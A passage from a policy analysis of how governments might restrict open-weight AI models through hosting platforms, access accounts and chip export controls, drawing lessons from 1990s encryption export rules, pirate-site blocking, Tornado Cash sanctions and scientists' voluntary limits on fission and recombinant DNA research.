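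The case is stronger for Tencent and Moonshot, because the draft would ban exports of some hacking tools outright. Removing offensive skills would keep a model well outside that category. But Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, gave a different reason at an event in November, saying that models would soon reach a point where "it's actually possible to do harm". CrowdStrike had also reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Z.ai had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before publishing its weights in August, two months before the draft.

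The developers may have known that restrictions were coming. Reuters reported in July, from unnamed sources, that the commerce ministry had met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. Such pressure could have affected releases long before October. If Tencent and Moonshot sold more capable versions inside China, export rules would be a likely reason they cut functions from the versions released abroad. If they cut the same functions everywhere, they were probably worried about misuse or about the Chinese government's wider safety plans.

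Leaving certain skills out of an open-weight model's training may be a better safeguard than training it to refuse. Users can remove refusals fairly cheaply, but they would have to teach the model any skill it never learned. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that leaving offensive material out of training was a good, though not perfect, balance between cost and effectiveness.

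### Hosting platforms and cloud companies

Hugging Face and the big cloud companies seem like good places to enforce limits on open-weight models, though users can replace them quite cheaply. There are few of these companies, their addresses are known, and an enforcer can check Hugging Face's public files to see whether a banned model is still there.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes the best case for enforcing a ban through hosting platforms and cloud providers. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was objecting to the White House's exemption of open models from its voluntary tests. He thinks a model that fails a safety assessment should be illegal, though he doesn't want to ban open weights in general. He also thinks people would struggle to get a banned model without a platform like Hugging Face,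 or to run one without servers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An American ban can reach all of these companies. Ordinary companies would then avoid the model as they avoid other things sold on the dark web.

The AI journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says people around the world share weights within minutes of publication, so a ban would stop only legitimate American users. Nathan Lambert similarly argues that criminals could still get a model that America had banned and China hadn't. MacCarthy replies that people make the same argument about guns, but governments still ban guns, copyright infringement and child pornography.

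MacCarthy is right that a law can be useful even if some people break it. A ban that stopped nine out of ten people who wanted to use a model for petty fraud would prevent most of that fraud, but if it stopped nine out of ten people who wanted to start a pandemic, the tenth could still kill millions. He also underestimates how easily people can get models without the big companies. LLaMA's leaked weights spread through BitTorrent in 2023, without a hosting platform.

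Running a model is harder than copying it, at least for the largest models. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* says laptops with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, due on sale this autumn, can run models with roughly 120 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Even compressed to half a byte per weight, it would take up 1,400 gigabytes, about the combined memory of eleven such laptops. Anyone who wants to run the strongest open model therefore needs to rent or buy servers, but a company that buys its own can run the model without any cloud provider knowing.

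A cloud company can easily identify a model that it offers to customers itself. If it only rents out servers, it would have to inspect customers' files to find out which model they were running, which many of them would hate. A rule is harder to enforce when a model is popular, because there are more copies, more small hosts and more customers willing to switch providers.

### Banning release, hosting or use

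People who argue about banning open-weight models often mean different things by a ban. A ban on release bars developers from publishing the weights. A ban on hosting bars platforms and cloud providers from storing or running them for others. A ban on use bars customers from running the model, even on their own machines.

In Anthropic's July post, Dario Amodei objected to a ban on use, writing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He is surely right that the businesses such a ban would affect most are unlikely to be bad actors. His point is less convincing against a ban on hosting, because a criminal can also download a file from Hugging Face or rent an American server. Removing both options would at least make that criminal spend some time and money.

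A government can also restrict use by blacklisting the developer. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that others need a licence to supply with certain goods. SiliconANGLE cites an Axios report that the department considered adding several Chinese AI labs in 2025, which would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without a licence. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table". The list mainly restricts what others may send to a listed company, so lawyers might well dispute how far it covers downloading a file that the company has already given away. Large companies might stop using the model anyway to be safe.

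The United States could enforce a ban on release against American developers, who can't easily hide a launch, but not against Chinese ones. Export controls on new open releases would also have limited reach. An article in Just Security argues that they would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

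Meyers and his co-authors also ask what a ban on open weights would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. If an American ban on hosting forced Hugging Face to remove a Chinese model, a French hospital that downloaded its models there would also lose access, although no French law had banned the model. The French government might then want a platform of its own, which would make later American hosting bans less effective.

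MacCarthy agrees that foreign hosts are the main gap, and he proposes cooperating with China on narrow shared dangers such as biological weapons. He thinks the United States would have more to bargain with if every model had to pass American safety tests before entering the U.S. market. He and Lambert disagree mainly about whether a national ban is worth having before other countries agree to one. Such a ban probably is worth having for a model that is dangerous mostly in amateurs' hands, but once the weights were out, it would come too late to stop a handful of experts from using a model to do something catastrophic.

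### Hosted-access accounts

The best closed models come from very few companies, which can log every request. Their customers can't easily replace these models as long as no open-weight model is as good. A provider can still have trouble telling who is behind an account.

In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for distillation. Spreading the work over so many accounts makes each one look ordinary. Collecting 12 million answers, for example, would take only 500 per account, and a busy programmer could easily ask for more than that in a month. Providers therefore have to look for patterns across accounts, and they lose business whenever they mistake an innocent customer for part of a campaign.

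Anthropic's number comes from its own investigation. Outsiders can't see the accounts, so they can't check how Anthropic decided which were fraudulent or who was behind them. The number also doesn't show how much the rivals' models improved. In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building "a sophisticated internal platform" to distil American models on a large scale. The accusation is serious, but it isn't evidence that others can examine.

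Uren reports that Dean Ball, now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. His doubt is more credible because OpenAI would benefit if people thought its Chinese competitors were only copying. Lambert also thinks distillation matters less as training methods change. Amodei, however, argues that distillation takes far less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If Ball and Lambert are right, closing every fraudulent account would slow Chinese developers only a little.

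Outsiders got into Mythos Preview during its private trial, as Lambert noted, even though a small trial with selected customers should be easier to guard than a product that anyone can buy. There doesn't seem to be a full public account of what they did with it, so it's hard to say how serious the breach was. Having fewer accounts makes unusual activity easier to notice, but each account becomes more valuable to a thief. However, unauthorised use of a hosted model doesn't give the intruder its weights, and the provider can cut off the intruder once it finds out.

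Stricter identity checks would stop some people from opening false accounts. They would do less to stop people from paying a real customer to pass on answers, and the price of that service would rise with demand. A provider can therefore make evasion more expensive without knowing how many people still pay for it.

### Chips

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model. Nvidia designs most of the best ones, and China can't yet make enough good substitutes. Chips are also physical objects, so someone has to move them or let others use them remotely. By the three tests, chips should be the strongest chokepoint.

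FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours export controls, says the controls can delay China's development of frontier AI, make it more expensive, and give the United States time to spread its own AI faster. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but argues that developers such as DeepSeek have adapted by making their models more efficient.

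Suppose Chinese developers have a fifth of the computing power of American ones, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given capability every year. The Chinese developers would then reach each capability about 2.3 years after the Americans, because computing needs have to halve about 2.3 times to fall to a fifth. The best Chinese open-weight models are actually only months behind. Distillation, better engineering or access to more chips than the rules allow could each explain part of why the gap is shorter.

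Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, because smugglers don't file customs forms. Amodei called the smuggling "rampant" in July but gave no number. Licensed sales, however, leave records. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues describe licensing records that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026. According to those records, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

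None of those chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since stopped H200 shipments to China, so the records don't show that Chinese companies received 880,000 chips. Demand can still weaken a control without smuggling. In this case, Nvidia wanted the sales and lobbied for them, and the government agreed to approve them. A chokepoint company that stands to lose a lot from a rule will also be good at arguing against it.

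The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, shows how slowly enforcement can work. The company faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. According to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce Department agents looked into suspected smuggling for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The listing isn't a conviction, and a customer that has already received its chips can keep using them.

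A Chinese developer could rent restricted chips in a data centre abroad and train a model there instead of smuggling the chips into China. The Commerce Department's interim rule of November is meant to stop this, but it is too early to know how well it works. The rule relies on data centres knowing who is really renting from them, which is hard to establish, as it is for Anthropic with its accounts. A developer could rent through a company in a third country, and the data centre would have a financial reason not to ask who the real customer was.

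Stricter controls may follow. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Lau and colleagues also describe a revised bill in Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, but lawmakers were still circulating versions of the text at the start of December.

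Even strict chip controls would mostly affect models that developers haven't trained yet. According to an article in Just Security, controls can still gain time and impose costs, but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because so many people around the world now adapt and improve published models. Someone who already has the weights of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 needs only a few servers to run them, which customs officers are unlikely to notice.

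## Encryption, file sharing and Tornado Cash: controls under strong demand

In the 1990s, the US government tried to keep strong encryption from leaving the country, although anyone could carry it out on a floppy disk. British courts later tried to keep people off pirate film sites, and in 2022 the US Treasury banned dealings with Tornado Cash, a program that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments. Many people wanted the software and films, and copying them cost almost nothing. None of the controls got rid of the copies, but they changed many people's behavior. Researchers have measured some of those changes much more carefully than anyone has yet measured the effects of restrictions on AI models.

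### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A computer that tested a million keys a second would take about 13 days to try every 40-bit key and nearly 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key.

Until the 1970s, the most advanced encryption techniques were secret and served mainly soldiers, diplomats and spies, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). When businesses began to want encryption too, the US government kept treating it as a weapon. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains that before 1996, the State Department's list of munitions included encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits. Americans could use encryption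 of any strength at home. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners one with 40-bit keys.

In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann finished PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email, and people abroad soon had copies. Customs officials investigated him for about three years on suspicion of exporting munitions without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him, and by then people worldwide were using PGP.

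In 1994, Philip Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, got officials to rule that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could be exported without a licence, but that the same programs on a diskette needed one. MIT Press then published PGP's source code as a book, which foreigners could buy and scan.

The Clinton administration had offered a compromise in 1993, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt phone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold part of a key that could decrypt them for an authorised wiretap. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people bought phones with the chip anyway. It was meant to be a lawful substitute for uncontrolled encryption, but people who worried about eavesdropping had little reason to want a phone the government could tap, and foreign customers had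 even less.

In late 1996, the administration moved export control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department and relaxed the rules. For two years, companies could export 56-bit products if they submitted a plan for adding "recovery" features, which let someone other than the user access the key. Companies could export products that already had these features after a single review, whatever the strength of the encryption.

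The rules of 14 January 2000 removed most of the remaining export controls on encryption. Companies could export ordinary retail products with keys of any length after a review, and people who published open-source encryption mainly had to tell the government where to find it. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) says the government kept reviews before sale, reports afterwards and a licensing process for foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern".

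### Why the government gave way

Businesses had wanted looser rules for years, and in 1996 they got support from the National Research Council, a fairly neutral source that had spent two years on a study requested by Congress. The council concluded that widespread private use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. It advised the government to allow exports of products with 56-bit keys and to relax the controls gradually without abolishing them.

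In 1998, a government advisory committee on encryption exports cited the German company Brokat as an example of how American companies had lost business because of the controls. Brokat, which hardly existed four years earlier, had entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and it now had half the European market. Encryption brought in at most 10% of its revenue, so American companies had lost far more business than the encryption itself was worth. The committee thought the controls were a serious factor in competition, though not the only one.

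*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), from George Washington University, is the best count of foreign supply. It found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier survey in December 1997. At least 167 of them used methods stronger than the 56-bit standard. On average, the foreign products were about as good as American ones.

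Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned for looser export rules, helped pay for the survey. The researchers found most of the new products through web searches, so some of the increase may come from more thorough searching. Because the survey counted products rather than customers, it is good evidence that foreigners could get strong encryption elsewhere, but it doesn't show how many did. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world markets.

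*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* did the most to challenge the rules. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the licence amounted to censorship before publication. A federal judge agreed, as did two of three appeals judges in May 1999, although the judge in Karn's lawsuit had ruled for the government. The appeals court later withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did.

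Commercial demand probably did the most to end the controls. The government relaxed them in 1996 and again in 1998, before any appeals court had ruled for Bernstein. In September 1999, while still contesting his victory, officials announced the much broader changes made in 2000. Companies had also lobbied Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill in 1999 to promote online commerce, but the bill went no further.

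Foreign supply made the companies' argument much stronger, because officials could no longer say that blocking American sales kept encryption out of foreign hands. Litigation probably mattered most to academics and open-source developers, who had no sales to lose and wanted to publish without asking permission. But it may also have hurried the government, since the appeals ruling came only four months before the September announcement. There is no good way to quantify how much each factor contributed.

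### What the export controls delayed

The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products. PGP was free from 1991, yet many foreigners who used American browsers still had 40-bit keys in the late 1990s. The Commerce Department and NSA said in their study that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by GILC, a coalition of civil liberties groups that opposed the controls, called them the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption.

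Open-source developers mostly coped by moving the work abroad. When Netscape published its browser's source code in 1998, it removed the encryption to comply with the export rules. A group of programmers in Australia put strong encryption back within about a day, since American law didn't stop them from writing their own code. Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, explained how the rules affected Americans who wanted to join open-source encryption projects, and told anyone planning to distribute such software to consult a lawyer. Some developers evidently wanted to follow the rules, even though many of them disliked them.

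The delay also made ordinary users less safe. In 1995, a French graduate student used spare computers to break the 40-bit encryption on a Netscape message in eight days. In 2015, 15 years after most of the rules ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using export-grade keys.

Delaying the spread of strong encryption helps an intelligence agency because millions of people keep using weak encryption by default, even if careful people download PGP. A similar delay is much less useful for stopping a few determined attackers from using a dangerous AI model, because they will look for the equivalent of PGP.

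### Blocking one pirate site, then many

In April 2012, British judges ordered the country's main internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, which helped people find films and other files to download from each other. It was the most popular pirate site in Britain, with a reported 3.7 million users. The courts extended the blocks to 19 video piracy sites in November 2013 and 53 more a year later, but these orders did not remove any films from the internet.

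*The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared the three rounds of blocking, using records from a company that pays people to let it track their browsing. The records for the 2014 blocks included monthly figures on 24,620 people, but for privacy reasons the company released the earlier figures only as totals for ten groups of users.

The providers that blocked the sites served 98% of the market, so the researchers had no unaffected group of Britons for comparison. Instead, they compared people who had often visited the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never visited them. If the heavy users' visits to Netflix rose faster than everyone else's only after a block, the block had probably caused the difference.

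| Block | Visits to the blocked sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Fell 80–95% | Rose for similar sites | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Fell 80–90% | Fell for sites that store files, but not for sites like The Pirate Bay | Rose 8% among affected users |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Fell 88% | Fell | Rose 7–12% among affected users |

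After the 2012 and 2013 blocks, some heavy users also turned to virtual private networks (VPNs), which can bypass a block by making the user appear to be in another country. The 2014 figures on VPNs were inconclusive.

Danaher and colleagues think the later blocks worked because they made piracy more trouble. Most users of a single blocked site already know another, but when 19 or 53 sites are blocked, users have to find a new one, learn how it works and hope that it won't infect their computer. The researchers think it less likely that the blocks frightened people by making enforcement look stricter, because fear should have reduced visits to every kind of pirate site in 2013, and it didn't.

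However, lawful services had also improved between 2012 and 2013. Netflix opened in Britain in January 2012, only a few months before the first block, and many households hadn't yet tried it. By the later rounds it was well known, and many people would pay its starting price of £6.99 a month to avoid an evening of searching. The study can't fully separate the effect of making evasion harder from the effect of a better lawful alternative, because the court blocked the 53 sites in a country where Netflix was already available.

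The blocks also changed people's habits less than the percentages suggest. The 2014 increase was about one extra visit to a paid streaming site per affected user every four to six months. The 122 heaviest users in the panel went from one such visit a month to about three, but they still visited unblocked pirate sites 62 times a month, down from 179. The researchers made no claim about how much of that fall the blocks caused, because these visits had already started to decline. They estimate that the 2014 blocks brought in 44,000 to 60,000 extra subscribers, equal to 2–3% of Netflix's British growth that year.

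The study followed each block for only three months, so some people may have gone back to piracy later. In Sweden, a law that made it easier to take pirates to court raised music sales by 36% for six months, but sales fell back when people saw little enforcement. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports that a later study led by Danaher again found more lawful viewing, and that he still wants longer-term research. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* describes other research that found only a marginal gain in television viewing. The film industry's trade association funds the university programme behind the British study, though the researchers say it had no control over their work.

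Removing pirated files seems to work better than blocking one route to them. When the US authorities shut down Megaupload in 2012, the site was storing more than 25 million gigabytes of mostly pirated files, and links to those files on many other sites stopped working. Hollywood's digital revenue rose by 6.5–8.5%. When the German authorities shut down Kino.to, which mostly linked to films stored elsewhere, new linking sites replaced it.

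Ordering only Hugging Face to remove an AI model would resemble the first British block, and removing the model from dozens of hosts would resemble the third. But even a large number of blocks would inconvenience someone who wants a model's weights less than someone who pirates films. People who pirate films want new ones every week, so they have to keep finding working sites, while someone who wants a model's weights has to find them only once and can then keep using them until a better model comes out.

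### Tornado Cash: sanctions on a program

Tornado Cash is a set of small programs, called smart contracts, that run on Ethereum. Ethereum is a public record of payments that thousands of computers keep jointly, so anyone can see which address paid which. A user who wants privacy puts one unit of Ethereum's currency into a Tornado Cash pool and later withdraws it to a new address. If 1,000 people have each put in one unit, an onlooker has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing which deposit the withdrawal came from. In 2020, the developers gave up the ability to change the contracts, so nobody could switch them off.

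On 8 August 2022, the U.S. Department of the Treasury barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, a virtual currency mixer. *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) said that people had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

GitHub took down Tornado Cash's code and suspended its developers' accounts. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, soon reposted the code for teaching and research. In September, the Treasury explained that Americans could still copy, discuss and publish the code, and GitHub restored it. GitHub had gone further than the sanctions required, as some critics thought the Linux maintainers did with their Russian colleagues. The contracts kept running throughout because they didn't depend on GitHub.

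In *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) found that the average number of weekly deposits to Tornado Cash fell from about 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 afterwards, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. The number of new addresses making deposits each week fell from about 297 to 70. The main websites for using Tornado Cash had gone offline and some large cryptocurrency exchanges had begun to block it, so using it took more skill.

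Despite this, the pools filled up again. All except the one for the largest deposits held more money on average after the sanctions than before, because people who did deposit tended to leave their money in. Users could therefore still hide among other depositors, though fewer new people were joining.

Payments on Ethereum also go through intermediaries, who could refuse to process them. Specialists called builders assemble payments into blocks, and a proposer chooses which block to add to the record. In the first year of the sanctions, a growing share of blocks included payments to or from Tornado Cash. Six of its users had challenged the sanctions in court, and it wasn't clear whether the Treasury could sanction a program. On 17 August 2023, a federal judge ruled that the Treasury could. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks were leaving out Tornado Cash payments.

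The ruling didn't change the rule, but it raised confidence that the rule was lawful and made punishment more likely. The first effect would fit Tyler's view that people obey an authority they regard as legitimate, but we can't tell from the figures which effect mattered more to the builders.

The payments still went through. Among the builders in the study, one company, Titan Builder, assembled nearly all the blocks containing Tornado Cash payments from then until December. It had built about 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks that year. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so a payment that only Titan would accept had to wait about two minutes on average. Refusal by nine tenths of the market therefore delayed money launderers very little. If Titan had also refused, they would have had to rely on much smaller builders.

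Brownworth and colleagues also checked whether intermediaries were processing the payments for profit. Blocks with Tornado Cash payments earned proposers 15–23% less in fees than other blocks, so the researchers concluded that the motive was philosophical. The lower fees do make profit an unlikely motive, but some intermediaries may have been outside the United States, thought the sanctions didn't apply to them, or never set up a filter. The researchers mention the first two possibilities and warn that refusing to cooperate isn't proof of breaking the law.

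Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (2024) called the results of the sanctions mixed after two years. Ari Redbord of the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs told DL News that sanctions had worked better against exchanges run by a single company, such as Suex and Bitzlato.

On 26 November 2024, an appeals court sided with six Tornado Cash users who had challenged the sanctions on it. The law lets the Treasury block foreigners' "property", and the judges held that smart contracts nobody can change aren't property, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. The lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, but the appeals court replied that a vending machine has an owner, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). The Treasury didn't appeal, and it lifted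 the sanctions in March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues".

Governments could still prosecute the people who wrote the program. A Dutch court sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison in May 2024 for laundering $1.2 billion, Unlock Blockchain reports. American prosecutors had charged two others in 2023.

The appeals ruling probably wouldn't protect a hosted AI model, because its provider can change it or turn it off. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* makes the same point about cryptocurrency services that someone still controls. Published weights look more like Tornado Cash's contracts, since their developer can't take them back, but the developer may claim rights over them through a licence. The ruling interpreted existing sanctions laws, so Congress could write a new law that explicitly covered weights.

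### How far the parallels go

| | Encryption | Pirated films | Tornado Cash | Frontier open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to produce | Mostly one programmer's time, for PGP | Often millions for the film, almost nothing for a copy | A few developers' time | Usually many millions of dollars |
| Size | Fits on a floppy disk | Around a gigabyte | A small program | About 1,400 gigabytes for Kimi K3, compressed |
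| Hardware | Home computer | Home computer | Home computer, with Ethereum doing the work | Servers |
| Suppliers | 805 foreign products by 1999 | Dozens of sites, many of them replaceable | One set of contracts, with many intermediaries | A few developers, then anyone with a copy |
| Harm from one serious misuse | A crime that police fail to detect | A lost sale | Hundreds of millions of dollars laundered | Possibly mass deaths, if developers' fears are right |

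A frontier model's size gives it only limited protection against copying. Kimi K3's weights would fill about a million floppy disks or nearly a billion printed pages, which makes smuggling them out in print impractical, but a home connection of 100 megabits a second could download them in about 31 hours. The hardware needed to run the model is a bigger obstacle, though someone who can't afford it can pay a small host to run the model, much as Tornado Cash's users pay Ethereum's intermediaries.

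Frontier models differ most from encryption in how they are produced. In the 1990s, a capable programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics. Companies in 35 countries were therefore selling such programs, and export officials could not limit the supply by dealing with only a few of them. With a frontier model, a government might have to persuade or restrain only a few developers, at least until one of them published the weights.

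Foreign competition is also much stronger than it was for encryption. American companies still dominated the world's software market in 1996, so a limit on their exports affected most of the products that foreigners used and could weaken most of the world's browsers for years. The best Chinese open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed models, so a similar limit on American AI models might send customers to Chinese ones within weeks.

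Criminals also need law-abiding people to use Tornado Cash, because it hides criminal transactions among legitimate ones. Sanctions that drive those people away can therefore make laundering harder even if no criminal obeys. An AI model doesn't depend on its law-abiding users in this way. If law-abiding companies stopped using an open-weight model, a criminal's copy would work as well as before. The companies might stop improving the tools around it, but the criminal would hardly notice for months.

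The controls also had very different standards for success. A film studio gains if a tenth of pirates start paying, even if the rest never do. The Treasury can count a delay in laundering stolen money as progress, because investigators may intercept some of it. If a model could help someone start a pandemic, a control that worked as well as the British blocks did in 2014 would leave far too many people with access to the model.

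## Research communities that accepted limits on their own work

Governments and courts imposed the limits on encryption, pirate sites and Tornado Cash, but scientists have sometimes limited their own work, even in fields where people normally publish whatever they find. These scientists' agreements would be the closest precedents if open-model developers agreed among themselves to hold something back. Some of the agreements held, and at least one failed badly.

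### Nuclear physics: one refusal, then a war

In January 1939, physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed what happened next from private papers and interviews.

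In March, Fermi and Szilard found that splitting uranium did release neutrons. They finished writing up their results on the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi thought secrecy went against scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority of his colleagues and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the papers.

Szilard's friends then cabled Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which was doing similar experiments. Under their plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, to record who discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. The editor of *Physical Review* joined the plan, two leading British physicists backed it, and a group in Washington promised to hold back its own papers. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that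 anyone could keep the important results from military experts.

Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open exchange among scientists, and his team also had practical reasons. They couldn't believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the team might lose the credit, and therefore the money to develop nuclear power. They had also read a false news report that the Washington group had beaten them to their discovery. Weart thinks they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

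The Americans then published as well. Later that month, *Nature* published the French team's estimate of how many neutrons each fission released, and the estimate prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German physicists stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists kept publishing. Szilard held back his own paper on a uranium and carbon reactor, and in February 1940 John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, wrote that he would keep it until Szilard released it. Szilard also asked a government committee for help with secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up the chance to make their names. An admiral replied by suggesting that the scientists censor themselves.

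Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a system for withholding sensitive papers in the spring and early summer of 1940. Editors sent him papers they were unsure about publishing, he circulated them to a small subcommittee of the National Research Council, and he then told the editors whether to print them. He expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history of the bomb project, describes the arrangement as purely voluntary and "very successful in preventing publication". As German troops were defeating France, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the arrangement six months earlier.

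Breit's scheme was also easier to run than Szilard's. The Europeans were already keeping quiet, so he needed only American editors to cooperate, and a physicist who bypassed them would have had trouble getting credit for a discovery.

The secrecy may have mattered a great deal. Fermi and a student found in 1940 that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly kept the figure to himself. German scientists later got the measurement wrong and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. But voluntary secrecy depends on authors recognising that a result is dangerous. In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium because they hadn't seen its connection to fission.

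The limit ended after the war. Two papers on plutonium, submitted in early 1941, came out in 1946. APS News (2024) quotes the physicist Edward Condon agreeing with Tate that further delay "serves no useful purpose".

### Genetic engineering: a pause and then rules

In the early 1970s, the biochemist Paul Berg was working on ways to join DNA from different species, including genes from a virus that can cause tumours. A colleague worried that the combined DNA might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg hadn't planned to put it there, but he postponed the work because he couldn't be certain his staff were safe.

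Other researchers soon put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. Roughly, one type gave bacteria new resistance or toxin genes, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into them. Several of the 11 signatories did this kind of research, so the pause would also delay their own work.

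Many scientists protested the moratorium, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, and concluded that the research should resume under strict guidelines. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, was among the dissenters.

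The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued the guidelines in July 1976. They matched the precautions to the experiment. The mildest level of physical containment required ordinary good practice, and the strictest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For some experiments, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

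Scientists had good reasons to accept the limits. The NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke the rules. Congress was considering legislation, which might have been stricter. The guidelines also allowed for amendments, and the NIH relaxed them within a few years as researchers found that the dangers were minimal.

There was also hardly any industry to object. Herbert Boyer, another of the signatories, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. The seven-month delay kept no customers waiting, though an academic might have lost credit for a discovery because of it.

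### Bird flu: a pause that its authors could end

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help someone misuse the research.

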